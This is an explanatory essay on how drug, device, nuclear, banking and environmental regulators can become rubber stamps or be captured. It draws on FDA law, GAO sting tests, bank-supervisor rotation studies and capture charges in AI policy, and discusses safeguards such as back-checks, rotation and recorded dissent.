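# How to design approvals and inspections so that a regulator does not become a rubber stamp

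## What approvals, exemptions and inspections do

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors must approve a product before a company may sell, release or operate it. An exemption is a rule that lets a class of products or activities go ahead without full approval, usually on conditions. In an inspection, an outside body checks what a company actually does, at its site or in its systems. The inspection is unannounced if the company does not know beforehand when it will begin. A regulator can have all these powers and still become a rubber stamp, meaning that its approvals no longer depend on the evidence and so give the public no information about the product.

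US medicines law shows how the instruments fit together, partly because Congress added them at different times. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect and remove drugs already on the market, but not stop them from going on sale. In 1937, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested the liquid for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it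 also required proof that the drug works.

### One medicine under US law

Suppose a company has developed a new tablet for high blood pressure. The federal U.S. Code forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The application must contain full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The company needs human trials to get approval, but without approval it may not ship the tablets to the doctors who would run those trials.

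The U.S. Code (2020) directs the government to exempt drugs from approval if they are meant solely for investigation by qualified experts. It allows conditions, such as reports of animal tests before any human takes the drug and signed agreements from the trial doctors. The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), which treats the application's name as a synonym for "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". The second name is more exact, because the company gives notice that it claims an exemption. It may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the notice unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial. Commenters on the rules asked that most holds wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied, in the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug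 Product Regulations*, that the process gives reviewers little time to decide whether a study should start or continue.

Trials expose more people to a drug as more is learned about it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 usually involves no more than several hundred subjects and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand. FDA staff look after the subjects' safety and rights in every phase, and from phase 2 they also assess whether the trial can yield data good enough to decide whether the drug may be sold. During the trials, the company may not sell or test-market the drug, promote it as safe or effective, or prolong a trial after the data look sufficient. A company that could sell freely under the exemption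 would have little reason to finish its trials.

The exemption allows trials that show how the drug affects people, which neither a desk review nor a factory inspection can do. Trials can still miss rare harms because they include too few people. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing even once among 3,000 trial subjects.

Once the trials end, the company files for approval and the default reverses, so it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse if the tests are inadequate, if they show the drug to be unsafe or fail to show it to be safe, or if the factory's methods and controls cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts,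 though the agency may accept a single such trial with confirmatory evidence. If the agency finds that the grounds for refusal do not apply, it must approve the drug. The statute therefore ties both approval and refusal to findings, and gaps in the evidence count against the company.

Reviewers at this stage can weigh benefit against harm across all the studies for the use on the label, which no trial doctor or factory inspector is in a position to do. But because they work largely from the company's own account, they can judge whether the reported trials support the claim, but not whether a technician deleted a failed test or whether the plant can make a million tablets to the recipe in the file.

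A regulator has to inspect a site to see what happens there. Under the U.S. Code, FDA officers may enter a drug factory at reasonable times after presenting credentials and a written notice, and may examine its records, processes and controls. They may also visit the sites that ran or analysed the trials and copy the records there. During a factory inspection, they may not examine financial or pricing data, or most sales and personnel data.

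The FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), instructions to staff in force since 10 August 2026, sets two aims for these visits. They are meant to ensure that each plant named in an application can make the drug as proposed and that the submitted data are accurate and complete. Each inspection ends in a recommendation to approve the application or withhold approval. RAPS (2020), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that under an earlier version inspectors were to check the application's claims about the product against raw data at the facility. RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections* (2026) lists a data audit among the new version's four objectives. Staff decide whether a visit is needed based on risk, considering the plant's inspection history and alternatives to going there, so a drug can be approved without a new inspection of its factory.

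Inspections can also miss fraud. McDowall's *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections?* describes a fraud at Able Laboratories that came to light in 2005. The FDA had carried out seven preapproval inspections of the company and found no evidence of falsification. Then a whistleblower in the company's quality-control laboratories told the local FDA office about the problems with its data. One case can't show how often inspectors miss fraud, but it does show that a clean inspection record doesn't prove a company's data are genuine.

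After the tablet goes on sale, the agency can still withdraw approval if new evidence shows the drug to be unsafe, and it can order further studies. Companies are slower to complete these studies than the trials they need for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%.

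### What counts as approval regulation

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed an FDA-like regime for AI to Congress in 2023, and several licensing proposals followed. Carpenter and Ezell complain that the debate over an "FDA for AI" has relied largely on vague metaphors. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

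An approval system needs both a duty to test and a power to refuse. A licence that a firm can obtain without testing is only a barrier to entry. If firms must test and report but the regulator cannot refuse approval, the system is only disclosure, like the 2023 US executive order that made AI developers report certain test results to the government. The two parts also strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on particular test methods because it needs the results for its decision, and the firm does more testing because the regulator's bar for release is likely to be higher than its own. A drug company also wants to stay in good standing with the regulator because it expects to apply again with its next drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the decision.

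Under Salvador's definition, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, instead describe a government framework of licensing and certification that clears a product for development, production and marketing, though they also expect companies to demonstrate safety through extensive testing. A regulator that acts as a rubber stamp could still meet the licensing and certification part of their definition, but it could not meet Carpenter and Ezell's, which requires the regulator to use the data. Carpenter and Ezell's definition is therefore better for judging how a regime works in practice.

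It is still unclear whether this model suits AI. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for it exist yet, because a drug regulator deals with an identifiable molecule and well-studied kinds of harm, and AI so far has no equivalent of either.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator makes a false approval when it lets through a product it should have stopped, and a false refusal when it stops one it should have let through. The FDA can make either mistake at each stage of the tablet's progress. It can allow a dangerous trial or hold up a harmless one, and it can pass a bad factory or fail a good one.

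False approvals attract more attention than false refusals. Doctors can count the victims of a false approval, as they did in 1937, but most patients harmed by a false refusal never find out that they went without a medicine that would have helped them. A false refusal can also be hard to recognise at the time. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, turned down the application for thalidomide, a drug that later proved to cause birth defects. Until those defects came to light, outsiders could not have told from the outcome of her refusal whether it was a mistake.

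With a given quality of evidence, a regulator can reduce false approvals only by accepting more false refusals, and vice versa. A rule that requires refusal when evidence is missing, like the one in US drug law, makes false approvals less likely and false refusals more likely. Only better evidence can reduce both, so trials and inspections matter as well as the strictness of the final decision.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. This is different from rubber-stamping, although people often use the terms as if they meant the same thing. An agency with too few staff or too little time can stop weighing evidence even if no company has tried to influence it. A captured agency, meanwhile, may examine some applications very closely if they come from newcomers that established firms want to keep out.

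### Why a high approval rate proves little

Critics who suspect a rubber stamp usually reach for the approval rate. An invented example shows how badly it can mislead.

If 20 of 100 applications are for unsafe products, a careful review that catches 80% of the unsafe ones stops 16 and passes 4. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of the 80 safe products, it passes 76. The regulator then approves 80 products, 5% of which are unsafe. A hurried review that makes the same mistakes with safe products but catches only 40% of the unsafe ones passes 12 unsafe products and 76 safe ones, so 13.6% of the 88 approved products are unsafe.

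So far the approval rate is a correct guide, because the laxer regulator approves more. But companies choose what to submit, and if they expect a careful review, they may hold back products they know to be weak. This is the kind of effect one would expect from Carpenter and Ezell's account of incentives. Suppose companies hold back 15 of the 20 unsafe products. The careful regulator then receives 85 applications, refuses 4 of the 5 unsafe ones and again refuses 4 safe ones, so it approves 77 of 85.

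| Regulator | Applications | Approved | Approval rate | Unsafe among approved | Safe but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 80 | 80% | 4 (5%) | 4 |
| Hurried review | 100 | 88 | 88% | 12 (13.6%) | 4 |
| Careful review, 15 unsafe products held back | 85 | 77 | 91% | 1 (1.3%) | 4 |
| Refusal of 20 by lot (on average) | 100 | 80 | 80% | 16 (20%) | 16 |

The strict regulator now approves a larger share than the lax one (91% against 88%), but it lets through only one unsafe product, compared with the lax one's twelve. Someone who saw only the approval rates would mistake the strict regulator for the rubber stamp.

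The regulator in the last row refuses 20 applications at random and has the same 80% approval rate as the careful regulator in the first row. It could cite its refusals as evidence of rigour, even though they have nothing to do with the products.

These regulators differ in how much more likely they are to approve a safe product than an unsafe one. Under careful review, a safe product has a 95% chance of approval and an unsafe one 20%, a gap of 75 percentage points. When companies hold back their worst products, the approval rate rises from 80% to 91%, but the gap stays the same. Under hurried review the gap shrinks to 35 points, and under the lottery it is zero, as it would be for a regulator that approved everything.

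A real agency's records don't show how differently it treats safe and unsafe applications, because applications aren't labeled safe or unsafe. But a designer can build the regime so that someone can at least check whether the decision changes when the evidence changes and the product and company stay the same.

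## How capture happens and how to test for it

If an agency has become a rubber stamp because it is short of staff, hiring more examiners will help, but it will do little if the examiners already see every question as the company does. Anyone designing approvals and inspections therefore needs to know how an industry gains influence over its regulator and what evidence would show that it has.

### Four routes to influence

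In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. People now cite the article as the standard statement of "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He explained that the industry has a strong reason to pay attention to its regulation, while most voters do not. By his figures, US quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, that is about $25 each, too little to make most people study oil policy, let alone change their vote over it. The companies that gained from the quotas had good reason to supply a political party with votes, money and campaign workers. A politician who refused favours to ten large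 industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and few voters would notice what he had done for them.

Stigler thought that industries would usually rather control the entry of rivals than receive cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had protected existing airlines by not allowing a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

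Stigler's statistics are less impressive than his examples. He explained state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s fairly well. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where trucks threatened railways less and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. He also tried to explain when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers, but more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant.

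Regulators also depend on companies for information. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) modelled an agency that stands between Congress and a regulated firm. The agency may learn something about the firm's costs that Congress cannot see, and if the firm would profit from the agency's silence, it can reward the agency for keeping quiet. In their model, an interest group's power therefore depends on the gap in information between the industry and Congress. In the working-paper version, they reject the simpler view that whichever group will pay most captures the regulation. They propose reducing what is at stake. If a regulated firm may keep only a small part of any cost saving, it gains less by hiding its true costs, though it also has less reason to cut them.

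The company's information can bias a regulator's decisions even if nobody is dishonest. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that officials who regulate complex industries such as finance may favour the firms even when trying to serve the public, because they need specialised knowledge that only the firms have. He adds that such regulation can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation at all. Moss and Carpenter describe his argument in the *Conclusion* to a 2014 book on capture.

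Industry can also shape officials' beliefs about what is in the public interest. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. His evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments. People give more money to members of their own group even when researchers have formed the groups at random. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the label by chance.

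A trivia quiz is very different from a bank examination, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because officials always have other possible reasons for their beliefs. He offers an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to someone he thought was on the visiting team. The person answered, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regular regulator.

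Critics most often attribute capture to career prospects. An examiner who hopes for a better-paid job at a bank may avoid making enemies there. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, and adds that with so much movement, regulators and lobbyists are the same people at different points in their careers. That would affect their loyalties even if nobody were seeking a job. But a bank may also want to hire the examiner who found the problems everyone else missed, which would give an ambitious examiner a reason to be strict. Determining which effect is larger requires data on actual inspectors.

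### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what someone who alleges capture ought to show:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

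The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from the law's purpose. This definition works for a drug regulator with a detailed statute, but less well for a new technology on which the legislature has not yet acted.

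Many charges of capture fail because the accuser shows only that industry had a motive or benefited. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to grow friendlier to the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome. A benefit to industry doesn't prove capture either, because any regulation moves money around, and anyone who looks for winners will find some.

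Firms may stop opposing a rule without benefiting from it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a US standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and he presumed that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. But Carpenter and Moss note that inertia, broad public support for the standard, or the difficulty of changing any US rule would have produced the same silence.

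Some famous cases of capture have not held up on closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the existing stations. Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. According to Moss and Carpenter, every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. The Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that many people regard as the main modern example of capture, was also under pressure from voters and legislators. The Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the standard for showing capture, but Carpenter and Moss think that even there the industry's own part is hard to prove.

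They admit that their standard may miss real cases. A company that influences its regulator in private conversations leaves little evidence of intent. The standard is right for accusing a regulator of capture, but a designer can add safeguards without meeting it.

The remedy should depend on how much damage capture does. Moss and Carpenter subtract a regulation's costs (K) and the loss from capture (C) from its benefits (B). Leaving aside a small threshold in their version, they call capture weak if B − K − C is above zero, since the regulation is still worth having, and strong if it is below zero. Suppose a safety rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. If capture wastes 30, the public is still 10 better off with the rule, so it makes sense to repair it. If capture wastes 50, the public would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, though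 nobody has measured B, K and C across many agencies.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture by its direction. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler worried about, rules keep rivals out. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss believe corrosive capture has become the more common kind, and deregulation is a poor cure for it, since deregulating would give the industry what it wanted.

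### When two inspectors examine the same company

Inspectors' records are hard to compare because each inspector visits different companies, and one who seems lenient may just have better companies to inspect. US banking allows a fairer comparison because the Riegle Act of 1994 and later rules made state and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks, in fixed rotations of 12 or 18 months. The timetable did not depend on how a bank was doing, so neither supervisor could systematically examine it in its worse years.

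*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used the rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank. The rating, known as CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. About 5,000 state-chartered banks operated at the time. An early version of the study covered examinations from 1996 through 2010 at those with assets under $10 billion and a rating of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

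Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors also upgraded more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap in ratings was widest for management, where the examiner has the most room for judgement. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, so banks were probably preparing for a stricter inspection. In that case, the true difference between the supervisors is larger than the measured difference.

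Agarwal and colleagues rejected the explanation that this was a sensible division of labour, with a quick state check between thorough federal ones. A quick checker would have no reason to reverse the thorough examiner's findings, and the states became even more lenient, relative to the federal supervisors, when the local economy was doing badly. The leniency also seems to have done harm. States with softer supervisors had more bank failures, and a wider gap between the two supervisors at a particular bank predicted that it would later fail. The comparison between states proves little by itself, because a weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures, but the bank-level result is stronger evidence.

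Local unemployment contributed most to the leniency, and shortages of money and trained staff also mattered. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted the revolving door as corruption. The summary of their 2012 version, however, had listed capture by industry constituents among the causes. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs is not captured unless the bank worked to bring that about, though the public may still pay if the bank fails.

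Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite had already questioned the revolving door as an explanation for capture in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), a study of Australian nursing-home inspectors. They treated capture as several separate attitudes, such as identification with the industry, sympathy for its difficulties and a lack of toughness, and an inspector could have one without the others. The inspectors' links to the industry explained less of these attitudes than the usual theory predicts. Nursing homes cannot offer the salaries that investment banks can, so the result may not apply to industries that pay far more than government does. But studies of two quite different groups of inspectors now support the same conclusion, and a designer who puts all the effort into rules about future jobs is probably focusing on the wrong cause.

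### The false application

A more direct test is to send the regulator an application that it ought to refuse. The tester knows the right decision because they invented the product or company, whereas an agency's ordinary records don't show which decisions were right. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has done this several times. *Nuclear Security* (2007) and a 2016 report with the same main title describe tests of licences for radioactive material, *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes tests of an ethics board, and *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes tests of efficiency labels.

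| Year | What GAO submitted | What reviewers did | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Licence applications from two invented companies, one to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and one to a state | The NRC granted a licence. The state said it would visit first, and GAO withdrew. | The NRC suspended its licensing programme, then issued new guidance on when to visit or meet applicants |
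| 2009 | A trial of an invented surgical gel, sent to three private ethics boards | One board approved the trial and two refused | The board that approved it closed soon afterwards |
| 2010 | 20 invented products for the Energy Star label | The programme certified 15, refused 2 and did not answer on 3 | The programme began to require laboratory reports before it granted the label, and later independent testing |
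| 2016 | Licence applications from three invented companies with empty rented premises | Regulators refused two and granted one | The NRC and the states reviewed their screening and training |

The Energy Star result is the most damning, because one of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock, which nobody who read the application carefully could have passed. The radioactive licence cases are more useful to a designer, because they show that a visit helps only if the inspector is prepared to disbelieve the company. In 2007 the NRC granted a licence based on the paperwork. GAO's investigators then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and got two suppliers to agree to sell them material. The state regulator stopped the same scheme just by announcing a visit. By 2016 regulators were visiting the applicants, and they caught two of the three. In the third case, an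 official stood in an empty building and accepted the applicant's assurances about what would be there later.

These tests show whether a regulator has become a rubber stamp, but not whether anyone captured it. The NRC licensed invented companies without any industry lobbying it to do so. The samples are also small. One approval in three applications is compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, using a 95% confidence interval, and 15 in 20 is compatible with a rate from 51% to 91%. Finally, an invented company mainly tests whether the regulator checks that applicants are real, and an established firm with a real factory and a weak product would pass that check.

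A better test would send reviewers two files that are identical except for one decisive result, such as the death rate in the treated group, without telling them that a test is under way. If both files get the same answer, the reviewers are not using that result. Pairs also expose a regulator that refuses everything, which would pass any test made up only of bad applications. However, reviewers spend time on fake files while real applicants wait, and staff who feel tricked may become slower and more defensive. The tester also needs legal authority to deceive an agency and a way to stop an approval before anyone relies on it. A few well-made pairs a year would probably keep reviewers alert, but they would be too few to measure an error rate.

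### Signs in the ordinary records

Between tests, an observer has to rely on the agency's routine records, and the conditions attached to approvals are a good place to look. A regulator may approve nearly everything and still do useful work if it makes companies change the product, the label or the factory first. The observer should check whether the conditions differ from case to case and address particular findings, because an agency can paste the same boilerplate into every approval.

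Withdrawn applications matter because companies often pull out when they learn that a refusal is coming. GAO's scheme failed in 2007 when the state said it would visit and GAO withdrew its application. A count of refusals would have missed this check, which was the most effective one in the exercise. Companies also withdraw for commercial reasons, so the agency should record what it told them before they withdrew.

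Another test is how often managers overrule the staff who read the evidence, and in which direction. Part of a manager's job is to correct staff, so managers at a good agency will overrule some refusals and some approvals. If they only ever reverse refusals, and give reasons unrelated to the evidence, they are basing their decisions on something else. An agency where nobody is ever overruled is not necessarily healthier, since staff may have learned to recommend what their managers want.

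Back-checks, in which a second inspector independently repeats a sample of inspections, are the most informative of these records. Two competent inspectors will sometimes disagree, but neither should be consistently more lenient. The bank study was in effect a very large back-check, in which one side was consistently more lenient with the same banks. A back-check loses most of its value if the second inspector has seen the first one's report or answers to the same manager.

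### Safeguards and what they cost

Rotation moves an inspector to a new company before friendships and habits set in. This limits the relationships that Kwak describes and means that different people record findings about the same site. But a new inspector may need months to learn how a complicated plant works, and until then she relies more on what the company tells her. Rotation therefore weakens the company's social influence over her but strengthens its influence through information. Rotating between agencies carries a further risk. Before the Riegle Act, state and federal supervisors oversaw banks together in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that having them take turns saved paperwork but made supervision noticeably more lenient than having the tougher supervisor there every time.

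Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking a job in the industry, address only the influence of future job prospects, not the outlook of officials who came from the industry. They also make public service less attractive to specialists, especially where private pay is much higher, and an agency that cannot hire specialists has to rely on those employed by the companies it regulates. Given the evidence from banks and nursing homes, a short period for senior decision-makers seems worthwhile, but a long one for all staff probably does more harm than good.

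In 1974 Congress separated the licensing of nuclear power from its promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission had done both, and officials with both duties had reason to see refusing a licence as a failure of their own programme. Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate agency. Such a split needs two sets of experts, and the safety agency may lose touch with the latest technical work. It also removes only one cause of weak review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licensed GAO's invented company in 2007.

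Economists have argued for dividing power further, among several regulators of the same industry. Moss and Carpenter cite Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who reasoned that if each regulator holds only part of the information, a company has to make a deal with all of them, which costs more. But McCarty's work on complex industries suggests that if no regulator has enough expertise to begin with, dividing it leaves each of them more dependent on the company. An agency should therefore build its own expertise before its power is divided, by paying for training and career paths that do not depend on the industry. Outside academics can help, but they too may have ties to the industry that funds their field.

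Recording dissent takes fewer resources by comparison. If reviewers may put a written disagreement in the file and the decision-maker has to answer it, a later investigator can see whether evidence was rejected because of argument or pressure. This slows decisions, and some staff will dissent mainly to protect themselves. Kwak goes further and proposes appointing independent devil's advocates inside agencies. Colleagues may learn to discount someone whose job is to object, though, while a reviewer who rarely dissents and gives reasons is harder to ignore.

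In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy. They would give public-interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same power to sue the company that the regulator has. This addresses the problem that Stigler identified. Consumers who each lose $25 will not study the file, but a group acting for all of them might. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. The drawbacks are that more people would see trade secrets, negotiations would be slower, and the group itself may be captured or pursue aims most of the public does not share. The evidence that Moss and Carpenter review suggests that consumer representatives work best when they share a clear purpose and combine legitimacy with expertise. In a highly technical field, expertise will be the hardest of these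 to find.

### The two charges in AI policy

People accuse AI developers of capture in both of the directions Carpenter and Moss describe, one of which is weakening rules. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. In a paper sent to officials in 2022, the company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The draft the European Parliament later approved did not treat such models as inherently high-risk.

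This charge has better evidence than most, because OpenAI's action is on record and the outcome matched its request. The evidence still doesn't prove capture. Other companies and some governments wanted the same outcome, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI influenced it. There was also a respectable argument for regulating risky uses of a model rather than the model itself. Someone who rejects that argument may call the outcome bad policy, but would need more evidence to call it capture.

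The opposite charge is that developers seek rules to burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the developer Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through a strategy of fear-mongering, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied later that month that the company had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers.

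Sacks's worry has a sound basis in economics. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even safety rules with good overall effects can favour large firms. Big drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the costs of the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. But a benefit to big firms does not show that any of them designed the rule for that purpose. Amodei's point about the revenue threshold is relevant because a company trying to shut out small rivals would hardly want to exempt them. It is not a complete answer, because the exemption does not help a rival that is just large enough to fall under the law but much smaller than the leading developers, and a company may honestly believe in a rule that also suits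 it.

The public evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for either charge. If AI developers came to need a regulator's approval, the two kinds of capture would affect its reviews differently. If developers had weakened the regime, reviewers would pass files with serious gaps, regardless of who sent them. If the leading firms had turned it against newcomers, reviewers would ask more of an unknown company than of a famous one with the same evidence. A tester could check for this by sending the same file under two names, one famous and one unknown.

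## Deciding what needs approval and what is exempt

A regulator that gives every product a full review soon has no time to review any of them well. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court put the FDA's full review of a medical device at about 1,200 hours and its short review at about 20. The FDA now clears roughly 3,000 devices a year by the short route. Giving them all the full review would take 2,400 reviewers working 1,500 hours a year each. With 150 reviewers, the FDA could spend 75 hours on each device, whether a hip implant or a thermometer.

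Exempting some products gives reviewers more time for those that need review. But the regulator exempts a whole class at once, before anyone has seen the individual products. If the products in that class change, or companies decide for themselves what belongs in it, the regulator can let products through for years without evidence about any of them. Its exemptions then become a rubber stamp, even if its staff review full applications carefully.

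### Similarity to an earlier product

The short route for devices is named after section 510(k) of the US food and drug law. Before selling a new device, the company notifies the FDA and names an older device, the predicate, that it says is similar. The FDA first checks whether the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Once the FDA clears a device, another company may use it as a predicate. The first predicates were devices already on sale when Congress set up the system in 1976, and the FDA had never reviewed most of them for safety.

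A chain of comparisons can lead to a bad device even if each comparison is reasonable. Suppose that 3% of hip implants fail within five years, and that each new model's failure rate is a tenth higher than that of its predicate, the earlier model it is compared with. A small trial could not distinguish 3% from 3.3%. After 15 such steps the failure rate is 12.5%, about four times the original, although no reviewer accepted an increase that large.

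DePuy's ASR XL hip implant had a metal ball that moved in a metal cup, and wear could release cobalt and chromium into the patient's body. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its design in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through dozens of devices and more than five decades, back to metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had since abandoned. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British registry data, about 13% of patients with the XL needed another operation within five years.

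Congress intended the riskiest types of device to go through full approval eventually, but it let the older types use the short route until the FDA issued a rule for each one. The FDA did not finish the rule for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

A full review might not have caught the problem either, since a two-year trial can miss failures that appear in the fourth or fifth year. There is also a good case for the short route, because most cleared devices cause no serious harm and companies would make fewer improvements if they had to run a trial for every improved screw. Still, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that the route could not assure safety because it mostly tests similarity, and recommended replacing it. A less drastic remedy would be to allow comparison only with devices that have themselves been properly tested.

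### Exclusion by category

US environmental law requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them. An agency can exclude a category of decisions from individual study if it finds that they normally have no significant effect, singly or together. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, created such exclusions for drilling plans in the central and western Gulf of Mexico in the 1980s, when deepwater drilling was still rare.

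In April 2009 the service used an exclusion to approve BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well, in about 5,000 feet of water. It relied on earlier environmental studies of leasing across the Gulf, which had not analysed a catastrophic deepwater blowout in any detail. A year later the well blew out under the *Deepwater Horizon* rig. Eleven workers died, and the government estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

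The exclusion had exceptions for "relatively untested deep water" and for new or unusual technology, which could have required the service to look more closely. BP's plan gave a worst-case blowout of 162,000 barrels a day, which might also have prompted a closer look, though BP called a spill unlikely.

The service also collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and lease payments, so delaying drilling delayed its own revenue. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety. But the law gave the service only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and many elected officials wanted more drilling, so revenue was probably not the only reason for the exclusion. After the disaster the Interior Department divided the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

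An environmental study in 2009 probably would not have prevented the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which followed a failed cement job and a misread pressure test in April 2010. But a study could have forced BP and the government to plan for a deepwater spill. They had no proven way to stop one, and the oil flowed for 87 days.

### Self-declared safety

In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA approval for food additives, but it exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. Lawmakers had ingredients such as vinegar and flour in mind, according to *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. The safety standard for GRAS substances is no lower than for approved additives. There must be a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the data that establish it must be public, according to FDA's economic analysis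 *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*. But the manufacturer may decide for itself that its ingredient meets this standard, and it does not have to tell the agency.

The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), the rule that still applies, made it formally voluntary for companies to notify the agency about such substances. By March 2025 companies had filed more than 1,200 notices. But according to Holland & Knight, at least 1,000 substances had entered human food without any notice as of 2011. The FDA could not refuse those substances because it did not know about them.

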